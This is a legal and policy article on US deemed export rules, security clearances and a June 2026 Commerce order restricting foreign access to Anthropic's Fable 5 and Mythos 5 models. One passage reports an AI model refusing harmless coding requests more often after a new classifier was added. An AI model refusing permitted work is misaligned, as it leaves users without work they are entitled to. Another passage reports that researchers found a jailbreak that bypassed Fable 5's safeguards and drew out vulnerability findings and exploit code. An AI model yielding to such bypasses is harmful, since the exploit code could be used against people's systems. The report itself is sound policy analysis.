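# US deemed export rules and security clearances as barriers to foreign staff and observers at AI companies

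## How US law decides what a foreign national may see

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. US law treats the release as an export to that person's own country. An engineer in San Francisco who explains a controlled design to a foreign colleague is therefore exporting it, and the company may need a government licence first. Just Security's July 2026 article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that defence contractors, chip makers, aerospace firms and research universities have worked under this rule for decades.

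The rule has recently become pressing for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Many of their researchers come from abroad. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own employees, could access two of its models. The department lifted the requirement on 30 June. Foreign governments may also want to send their own people to test a model before its release or to check what a developer is doing.

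Security clearances fall under a separate body of law from the deemed export rules. They concern classified information, and the requirements apply to Americans as well as foreigners. Discussions of foreigners at AI companies often treat the two as one. The practical result also differs a good deal from one person to the next. Examples include an Indian engineer working at a US developer on an H-1B visa (the temporary visa for skilled workers), a British government evaluator visiting the developer to test an unreleased model, and an observer from China checking what the developer does under a hypothetical agreement between the US and Chinese governments.

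### Why a conversation in California can be an export

Two sets of regulations contain the deemed export rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with civil and military uses. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence articles and related technical data. Items that fall exclusively under the ITAR are outside the EAR, so a company must first work out which regime covers a piece of information. Other agencies regulate some subjects. The Energy Department, for instance, controls exports of technology for producing special nuclear material, such as plutonium.

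The EAR definition of "export" is in section 734.13 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In the version current in August 2026, which appears in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the term covers a shipment or transmission out of the United States, and also the release of technology or source code to a foreign person who is in the country. The second meaning expressly excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. A foreign colleague may therefore receive a deemed export by reading a program's source code, but not merely by running the compiled program.

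BIS defines "technology" broadly, as the information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item, among other activities. The definition covers speech and whatever a person can learn by looking, so a conversation can be a release, and therefore an export. Without this rule, a company that may not send a set of drawings to a country could explain them to one of that country's citizens in a meeting room in California, and the citizen could fly home. The same conversation between two people who are not foreign persons is not an export.

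If an engineer explains controlled technology to the British evaluator in the developer's office, that is a deemed export, but if the developer sends him the same material in London, it is an ordinary export. Section 734.17 defines exports of encryption software separately. Under that definition, a transfer inside the United States counts as an export when the recipient is an embassy or affiliate of a foreign country. This might cover an evaluator who works for a foreign government but not the Indian engineer.

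A deemed export does not always need a licence. BIS warns in the same regulations that technology can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, which is required only where another part of the rules imposes one. JD Supra's *New Guidance for Foreign Employee Export License Applications* lists two conditions for needing a licence. The company must intend to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, and sending that technology to the person's home country must require a licence. The company can therefore show the Indian engineer any technology it could send to India without a licence.

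Under the ITAR, by contrast, a US person needs a licence for any oral, visual or documentary disclosure of technical data to a foreign person unless the regulations expressly exempt it, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of the federal regulations. The requirement applies equally to meetings, telephone calls and emails. Section 120.50 of title 22, the counterpart of the Commerce rule, covers the release of technical data to a foreign person.

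Arms regulations can matter to a software company because, according to Just Security's article, a frontier model's output can sometimes amount to controlled technology or technical data. Testing whether a model can help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or carry out a cyberattack, could release controlled information to the person running the test, who may be the British evaluator. The developer cannot always know in advance which set of regulations the model's answer will fall under.

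*Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026), a US law firm's note for employers, puts civil and administrative penalties at roughly $374,000 or more per violation under the EAR and over $1.2 million under the ITAR. Criminal fines can reach $1 million per violation, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

### Who counts as a foreign person

Both sets of regulations restrict access by "foreign persons", a term they define almost identically. Under the EAR, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a "protected individual" under a provision of immigration law. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that protected individuals include refugees and people with political asylum, if they meet all the conditions in the statute. BIS's examples of people the rule covers include tourists, students, scholars, technical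 experts, military personnel and diplomats.

Permanent residence makes the largest practical difference. The Indian engineer is a foreign person while she holds an H-1B, because a work visa does not change her status under export law. UW Research's *Foreign Person*, a university compliance page, makes the same point about study visas. She stops being a foreign person on the day she becomes a permanent resident, and her employer can then show her controlled technology on the same terms as an American colleague. This is true even though she is still an Indian citizen with the same family and friends, because the rule depends on legal status and does not try to measure loyalty.

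This also makes the phrase "foreign national" ambiguous. An Indian citizen with a green card is a foreign national in ordinary English but not under the EAR, which uses the term as a synonym for "foreign person", a category that excludes green-card holders. Even BIS sometimes uses the ordinary sense, as when its answers to common questions describe a green-card holder as a foreign national to whom the rule does not apply. An order or company policy that bars "foreign nationals" may therefore exclude many more people than export law does, depending on which sense its drafters meant.

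"US person" is mostly the opposite of "foreign person". The ITAR definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), covers permanent residents, protected individuals (who by statute include citizens), companies incorporated to do business in the United States, and governmental bodies at every level. Under the EAR, BIS counts any person in the United States as a US person for certain sections, including the ban on supporting the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Indian engineer working in California is therefore a US person under that ban but a foreign person under the deemed export rules.

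Organisations can be foreign persons too. The definition in eCFR's *Foreign person*, current to June 2026, includes foreign governments, their agencies and international organisations, as does the EAR definition. The British evaluator and the Chinese observer are therefore foreign persons, and so are the governments that sent them. An American inspector working for an international body would not be a foreign person, but her employer would be, so a report that passed controlled technology back to headquarters would still need checking against the export rules. Diplomatic rank does not exempt anyone from the rule, since BIS names diplomats among the people it covers.

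### Which country receives the export

A release that counts as an export must be assigned a destination, because the licence requirement may depend on it. The EAR and the ITAR determine the destination differently.

Under the EAR, the destination is the country where the foreign person most recently obtained citizenship or permanent residency, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. An Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada counts as Canadian for this purpose, and a British citizen who later became a permanent resident of China counts as Chinese. If someone's status is uncertain, BIS tells companies to ask it, and it then weighs the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

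Under the ITAR, a release counts as an export to every country in which the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, not just the most recent one. CustomsMobile, a private copy of the federal regulations, carried this wording of section 120.50(b) in May 2025, and Boston College's *Key Definitions* sets the same wording beside the EAR test. A former citizenship therefore counts even if the person gave it up decades ago, but a lapsed residency does not.

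| Person receiving the information in the United States | Destination under the EAR | Destination under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Indian citizen on an H-1B visa, no other status | India | India |
| Indian citizen, later a permanent resident of Canada | Canada | India and Canada |
| British citizen who used to be a Chinese citizen | United Kingdom | United Kingdom and China |
| British citizen, later a permanent resident of China | China | United Kingdom and China |
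| Indian citizen with a US green card | No deemed export | No deemed export |

Suppose the British evaluator was born in Shanghai, grew up a Chinese citizen and became British at thirty. For dual-use technology under the EAR, the developer treats him like any other Briton. For technical data under the ITAR, a release to him is also an export to China. According to Just Security, the State Department has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, so it would probably refuse the application despite his British passport. A government that wants its evaluators to run weapons-related tests at a US developer would have to know every citizenship each one has held.

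Guides for employers often shorten these rules to "country of citizenship". Upadhyay and *Deemed Export*, a page from the SLAC national laboratory in California, both do this. The shortcut gives the right answer for the Indian engineer, but under either set of regulations it can give the wrong answer for anyone with a second citizenship or a residence permit from a third country.

### Three gates: the export licence, the personnel clearance and the facility clearance

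A foreign visitor may need up to three permissions from the US government before seeing something at an AI developer, and getting one does not guarantee the others.

An export licence permits a company to release controlled technology to a foreign person. BIS issues licences under the EAR, and the State Department issues them under the ITAR. A company needs one when the information requires a licence for that person's country. The information is usually unclassified, and Americans never need an export licence to receive it in the United States. The company, not the individual, applies for the licence, and BIS returns any application that lists more than one foreign person (BIS, 2024).

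A company may need an export licence for a foreign worker even if she has a visa. When it petitions for an H-1B worker, it has to certify on the immigration form, Form I-129, either that it needs no licence to release controlled technology to the worker or that it will obtain one before giving access. Upadhyay warns employers against treating this as a formality, because the certification is a recorded statement to the government about the company's export position. The Indian engineer's employer should therefore have worked out whether it needed a licence before she arrived. If she later moves to a more sensitive project, the company has to check again.

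A personnel clearance is the government's finding that a person may be given classified information. The requirement applies whatever a person's nationality, so an American engineer without a clearance may not see the information either. The Defense Department, through its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, investigates and clears most people who work for government contractors. The Energy Department grants its own clearances for Restricted Data, the information on nuclear weapons design and nuclear material that is classified by statute. People cannot apply for a clearance on their own, and must be sponsored by an agency or an employer with classified work. A company's own vetting of its staff is not a clearance, even if the company uses the government's criteria, as Just Security's article suggests for the most sensitive jobs.

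A facility clearance is the corresponding finding that a company or site may hold or work on classified information. The Defense Department again handles most cases, under a programme that also serves many other agencies, while the Energy Department and a few others oversee their own classified contracts. A company needs a facility clearance when a contract or other government work requires access to classified information. It cannot nominate itself, even if its own research is secret, and must be sponsored by a government agency or by a contractor that already has a facility clearance.

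Only the export rules apply to the Indian engineer, because her employer does no classified work. The employer needs to know what she will see and whether India is a destination that requires a licence for it. The export rules also apply to the British evaluator, but the rules on classified information apply to him only if his tests draw on classified material, such as a government's secret list of the weapons knowledge that a model must not reveal. Neither a British clearance nor an American export licence would by itself let him see American classified information. The export rules apply to the Chinese observer as soon as someone explains controlled source code to him, even if the site holds no classified documents.

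A security clearance does count in US export law in one situation, which arises outside the United States. Suppose the evaluator's institute in London lawfully holds controlled American technology and wants to show it to an employee from a third country. That would normally be a "deemed re-export", which is treated as an export to the employee's country. Under section 734.20 of the EAR, it is not one if the institute has effective safeguards against diversion, the employee is a permanent member of staff whom no US restriction bars, the release takes place in Britain and the British government has given the employee a security clearance. Here BIS accepts another government's judgement of a person. The provision covers releases by organisations abroad, so a developer in California cannot use it to admit a visitor.

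## The June 2026 order against Anthropic, and the argument that export law did not allow it

Until June 2026, export law affected AI developers mainly through the controls on advanced chips. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied it to the use of a model. The government had never done this before, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a named item without publishing a rule. The department withdrew the requirement eighteen days later, before any court had decided whether export law allowed it.

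### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block answers to dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) dates the release of Mythos 5 to April, confusing the model with an earlier preview.

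Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute among those who tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had also approved the release.

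Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it and addressed it to chief executive Dario Amodei. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the requirement that Anthropic apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models, including any deemed export, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement would last until further notice, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

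CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered it to. Anthropic did so because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time and, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's note *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick may well have expected this result. In a reporter's post copied on Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Amodei tells him that the ban on foreign use means the model cannot remain available, and Lutnick answers, "That's the point."

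Over the following weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Under the letter, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign national employees, or to the entities "identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved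 the right to change the list at any time.

The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, an Indian engineer at Anthropic on an H-1B visa could therefore use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but the company still needed a licence before she could use Fable 5. The government probably treated the models differently because Mythos 5 was going back to organisations it had approved by name, whereas Fable 5 would have gone back to the general public.

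On 30 June Lutnick announced that BIS had withdrawn the controls in the 12 June letter. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports of either model, including deemed exports. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. It had added a classifier that, by the company's own measurement, blocks the reported technique for getting round the safeguards in over 99% of cases. The classifier also makes the model refuse harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government expanded early access to future models, and staff to help its evaluators test them. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, but did not explain which of these changes had altered the risk.

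### Whether the order covered permanent residents

The order covered fewer individuals than Anthropic's public description implied. Anthropic said the government had barred "any foreign national", including its own foreign national employees, and most press reports repeated the phrase, which in everyday use would include green-card holders. But the letter's operative sentence uses "foreign person", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the order relies on the definition in section 772.1 of the EAR. That definition excludes permanent residents and protected refugees, so Anthropic could have kept serving them inside the United States without a licence.

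The letter of 26 June instead uses the term "foreign national employees". The change makes no practical difference, because the letter grants an exemption that permanent residents did not need, and everyone who did need it is a foreign national under either meaning of the term.

In another respect the order was wider than Anthropic described, because it covered exports "to any destination worldwide" as well as releases to foreign persons. If using a model over the internet counts as an export, serving an American customer visiting London would have been an export to Britain. To comply without a general shutdown, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's location, citizenship and immigration status.

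The table shows which people in the United States Anthropic needed a licence for, assuming the government is right that using a model is an export. From 30 June, it did not need a licence for anyone.

| Person in the United States | Both models, from 12 June | Mythos 5, from 26 June | Fable 5, from 26 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian engineer at Anthropic on an H-1B visa | Licence | No licence | Licence |
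| Indian citizen with a green card | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| H-1B worker at a company on the list | Licence | No licence | Licence |
| H-1B worker at a company not on the list | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Visiting British government evaluator | Licence | Licence | Licence |

The distinctions had no effect on customers in June because Anthropic had cut everybody off, but they could matter if the government sends such a letter again. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. A company with that data could keep serving Americans and permanent residents, and the definition of "foreign person" would then determine which users lost access.

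### The government's case

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in countries of concern such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power in the 2018 Act to control emerging technology.

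The letter cited the risk of diversion to military intelligence but gave no supporting facts. Other people made those public. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rozenshtein summarises the administration's account of what followed, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. In that account, a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the jailbreak, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks described the jailbreak as allowing the "operability of a cyber weapon".

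The jailbreak plausibly explains the fear of diversion, although the government has not published the reasoning that connects them. Anyone with an ordinary account could use Fable 5, so if a jailbreak exposed the hacking skills that Anthropic had reserved for its Glasswing partners, a foreign intelligence officer with an account could use them. Semafor reports a separate worry about Mythos 5, that Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal argument, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence.

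Anthropic disputes how much the jailbreak revealed. When it repeated the work in the Amazon report, less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the weaker ones, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can check it. If Anthropic is right, a foreign intelligence service could already get everything the jailbreak provided from other models, including a Chinese one.

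The government could still reasonably reply that the order was a precaution. Anthropic concedes that it probably cannot make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and a minor bypass found within three days of launch might mean that somebody would find a serious one later. Rozenshtein thinks that Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign access in this way, by showing that the safeguards were inadequate.

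Some people suspected the government had other motives. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had designated the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable abilities. This history gives critics a reason to distrust the government's account of the facts, but it doesn't affect whether export law covers the use of a model.

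### Whether using a model is an export

A Fable 5 user sends a prompt over the internet to a server and receives an answer. The model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, stay on the server. Critics of the order say that nothing controlled has left the company, so there has been no export for the government to license.

Their best evidence comes from BIS, which has issued three advisory opinions on cloud services. Each is a letter applying the regulations to facts that an enquirer had described. The first, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009), decided that the EAR did not cover the service of selling computing capacity on which customers store data or run programs. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) explained that, in practice, this left responsibility mostly with the customer. A customer who puts controlled data on a cloud server may be exporting it, but the company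 that runs the server generally is not.

In January 2011 BIS considered cloud providers' foreign IT administrators, who can reach customers' data, some of which may be controlled technology. It concluded that letting them monitor and maintain the servers was not a deemed export of that data. Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* notes that the opinion covers only the customers' content. If the Indian engineer looks after servers that hold customers' files, her employer needs no deemed export licence for the files, but it may need one if she opens the employer's own controlled source code.

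The third opinion, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014), is the closest to the case of an AI model. The enquirer had asked about online stores where customers use a full-featured application in the cloud without downloading it. BIS extended its earlier reasoning to these stores. Fable 5 customers are in much the same position, because they use a program on somebody else's machine without holding a copy. Mayer Brown says that companies across the industry have relied on the three opinions, and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

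The opinions do not settle the matter. Nixon Peabody warned in 2011 that the first of them addressed a limited set of facts and that each new case needs its own analysis. The opinions of 2009 and 2011 concerned customers' data, whereas the item in dispute here is the provider's own model. All three also predate programs that can write an exploit or explain a weapon, so BIS had no reason to consider software whose answers might themselves be controlled technology. The government could distinguish Fable 5 on that ground, but it would have to make the argument, and Mayer Brown reads Lutnick as merely assuming in his letter that the power exists.

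The text of the regulations also favours the critics. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's essay points out that someone using Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release, because neither reveals the underlying technology.

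The essay expects Commerce to respond by citing distillation, in which a rival puts an enormous number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model can do, access might amount to a slow release of the technology. In reply, the essay draws a comparison with compiled object code, which the deemed export rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source from it.

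That comparison helps the critics only with people inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For a user in Toronto, they have to rely on the simpler point that Anthropic sends him only answers. Even if a court accepted the distillation argument, that argument would fit much better with a company that sends millions of queries than with an engineer who asks for help with a bug.

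Rozenshtein suggests a more promising argument for the government, based on the model's answers. The EAR controls some tools for carrying out cyberattacks, so an answer that explained how to build one could itself be controlled technology. This argument avoids the difficulty over release, because the model plainly releases its answer to whoever asked.

Harvard Law Review's essay objects that Lutnick did not write that order. He imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name, without mentioning particular answers or saying which controlled items they would help someone develop. An answer also does not exist until somebody asks for it, which makes a ban on all use look like a control on potential access. The argument would better support a narrower order, such as one requiring a licence before Anthropic released certain kinds of hacking instructions to a foreign person. Rozenshtein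 himself says it could justify a blanket ban only if Anthropic's filters do not work.

The government's position is strongest for the weights. According to both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay, giving a foreign person access to them is probably a release of technology, although the Trump administration had dropped an earlier control on weights in 2025. Very few people handle the weights, so an order confined to them would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees and none of its ordinary customers. Rozenshtein adds that such an order might have shut out some of the researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

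Most of these lawyers do not go as far as calling the order unlawful. Rozenshtein calls its legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that it covers all remote use. The Harvard essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The argument against treating access as an export is strong when an ordinary customer asks a model questions but weak when an engineer works with the weights. Lutnick's order did not distinguish between the two.

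### The bill that would cover remote access

Congress was already considering whether to give BIS the power that Lutnick claimed. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The law firm explained that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports, and that the bill would let it regulate remote access alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. Supporters mainly wanted the government to be able to stop Chinese companies from renting time in data centres on advanced American chips that they cannot buy.

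The House text of U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as access by a foreign person, over a network, to an item in a different location from that person. The Commerce Secretary must first determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition does not require the person to be abroad, so it would seem to cover the Indian engineer if she sat in California and used a controlled model on servers in another state.

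Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as evidence that existing law does not let BIS regulate remote access, since the House would hardly have needed to pass it otherwise. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the announcement of the Senate version from Senator McCormick's office, says only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access. A pending bill is weak evidence of what an older statute means, because legislators sometimes want to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. This bill is stronger evidence because BIS's own published opinions had said that the agency did not regulate these services.

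The bill has not become law. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*, a legislative tracker, shows it in the Senate Banking Committee, and the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass it on 25 June, in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). If the bill had been in force in June, Lutnick would have had a much firmer basis for controlling access. He would still have needed to show that a model is an item subject to the 2018 Act, a claim that Mayer Brown regards as itself novel.

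### A worldwide order without a published rule

Critics also object to the breadth of the order and the way the department imposed it. Section 744.22 deals with military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. A programmer in Canada or a Norwegian employee in San Francisco has no evident connection with Chinese military intelligence. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

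The government's best answer is that the section also covers diversion. A control on Chinese and Russian users alone would have been easy to evade, because someone in a friendly country can pass a controlled item on and a foreign agent can open an account from anywhere. This explains a worldwide control on the public version of the model better than it explains the inclusion of Anthropic's own staff, whom the company knows and can supervise. The department seems to have accepted this distinction for Mythos 5, since it exempted those employees after two weeks.

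The other provision in the letter, section 4817, might support a worldwide rule, since it concerns the importance of a technology rather than the country that receives it. But section 4817(b)(2)(B) requires Commerce to follow an interagency and public notice process before it identifies an emerging technology. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter, which Representative Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, what allowed it to skip the process. Commerce might answer that interim controls exist so that it can act before the process is complete.

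BIS can use section 744.22 quickly and in private, but the section applies to particular countries. Section 4817 may reach the whole world, but on the House members' reading the department has to consult other agencies and give public notice first. On that reading, neither section alone supports an order that is worldwide, immediate and secret.

BIS has regularly sent is-informed letters to chip companies about sales to China, and HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received some as recently as 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that these letters usually concern dealings with particular buyers who may be involved in weapons programmes, and that a public rule often follows. The Anthropic letter instead covered every foreign buyer and employee, and applied to products that had faced no export restriction the day before.

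Because the department published neither the letter nor its reasons, other developers could not tell whether their own models would qualify. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases, since no company can rule out a narrow jailbreak. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners after discussions with the administration. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method, in which BIS could identify the technical abilities that worry it and publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category of the EAR's list, so that all developers would know the threshold.

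The Harvard essay also considers whether the government could have used a different law. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so the Act can cover a service even when nothing crosses the border. However, the Act forbids controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may well count as such. The EAR has a comparable exception for software that is already widely disseminated, which, according to the essay, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed.

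### What Congress and the courts have done

Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, filed a case in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is a US company that makes software for litigators, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It called the harm from losing Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. According to the summary of the complaint in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers statute. It also argued that the models' output was informational material.

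The court never ruled on these arguments, because Legion voluntarily dropped its claims once the government had withdrawn the order, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* on 7 July. This suggests that such short orders may be hard to test in court. A developer has good reason to bargain with the department that licenses its products rather than sue, and a customer loses most of its reason to sue as soon as access returns. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had said that he filed because the government could do the same to another company, and it can still try, since the case ended without a ruling.

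Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that it had not gone through interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal agreement to send an is-informed letter. His answer is fair for section 744.22, which provides for such letters, but it does not settle the House members' question about section 4817, which has its own process.

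Representative Pramila Jayapal pressed Kessler on a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He added that assessing models is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The centre's assessment could show whether the evidence supported the order, and the four House members had asked for the technical evaluations behind it.

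Kessler also made clear that BIS might use the power again. An executive order of 2 June 2026 had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release, and the order states that it creates no mandatory licensing. When Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer take part, Kessler answered that developers now know BIS can restrict the spread of their models if they do not use the scheme.

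On 3 August five senators sent the administration a letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They accepted that the government might have been responding to real security concerns, but objected to a process that outsiders could not predict, and warned that customers would turn to Chinese models as a hedge. They gave the administration 30 days to answer nine questions. In one, they asked whether it intends to use export controls to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States, and how that would be consistent with existing law.

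## The case for keeping foreign nationals away from frontier models

Administration officials had floated barring foreign employees at US developers from frontier models before the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. Objections from industry reportedly kept the idea out of the June executive order. The order also became weaker before it was signed. According to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI, some in MAGA world fret*, President Trump called off a planned signing on 21 May, and the version he signed on 2 June cut the period for showing models to the government before release from the 90 days in an earlier draft to 30. Ten days later, the letter to Anthropic imposed roughly the restriction the officials had proposed, but only on that company's models.

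Humans First, a conservative-led group that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, makes a similar case in public. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) covers the group's platform, "America First AI Policy". The group's chair, Amy Kremer, a long-standing Trump supporter, told Fox News in late October that AI companies hold a lot of sensitive information under far fewer federal safeguards than other industries have.

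Humans First's position is less definite than the officials' proposal. Visa restrictions decide who may come to the United States, while the officials' bar would have applied to people the companies already employed. Casiano (2026), in *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn*, presents the group's complaint as a lack of vetting, which the government could presumably fix by vetting people. The strongest form of the view holds that access to frontier models should depend on citizenship.

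The group's origins are in dispute. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), a hostile article on a conservative site, repeats a Fox News finding that the group's first listed employees were staff of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that also lent the group start-up money. This may matter to Republicans deciding whether to trust the group, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

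### Why citizenship might matter

A developer can make its model weights harder for outsiders to reach by holding them on a few machines, encrypting them and watching for large transfers. But some employees need to get past these defences to do their jobs. Employees also hear things that a hacker could never copy from a server, such as why a training run failed or what the chief executive promised a customer in person.

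Citizenship matters in this argument because a state has more ways to influence its own citizens than most Americans. It can refuse to renew a passport, question a brother or offer a good job at home. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. A Chinese researcher might join a US developer with no wish to help her government, and three years later the police might visit her parents in Wuhan. A background check when she was hired would not have found this pressure, because it had not begun. The best reason for preferring a general rule to vetting is probably that an investigator can look for debts and secret contacts but cannot easily predict whom a government will threaten.

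However, the police could just as easily visit the parents of a naturalised American. Having family in China exposes the researcher to pressure, and her passport is only a rough sign of that. Someone who favours barring foreign nationals can reply that a rough sign is good enough when the possible loss is so large, because a company that dismisses an employee for leaking the weights still cannot get them back.

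Kremer's own argument is mostly about leaks of company information rather than theft of models. "You don't have to steal an entire AI model to get information," she says in the interview, as quoted by Mint. A rival could learn what a company is working on, who its partners are and whom it regards as adversaries. This worry is reasonable, because a competitor that learned which of five research ideas had worked could skip the other four, and a government negotiating with a developer would like to know what the developer had offered neighbouring countries. Acting on it would also mean barring foreign nationals from many more jobs, because a recruiter or salesperson may know a company's plans without having access to an unreleased model.

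Senior officials share the concern about insiders. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, said in October that commercial and state-sponsored espionage are both "realities" that AI companies must guard against, according to Asianet Newsable. He cited the arrest of an OpenAI engineer that month but did not say a state was behind the case.

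### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

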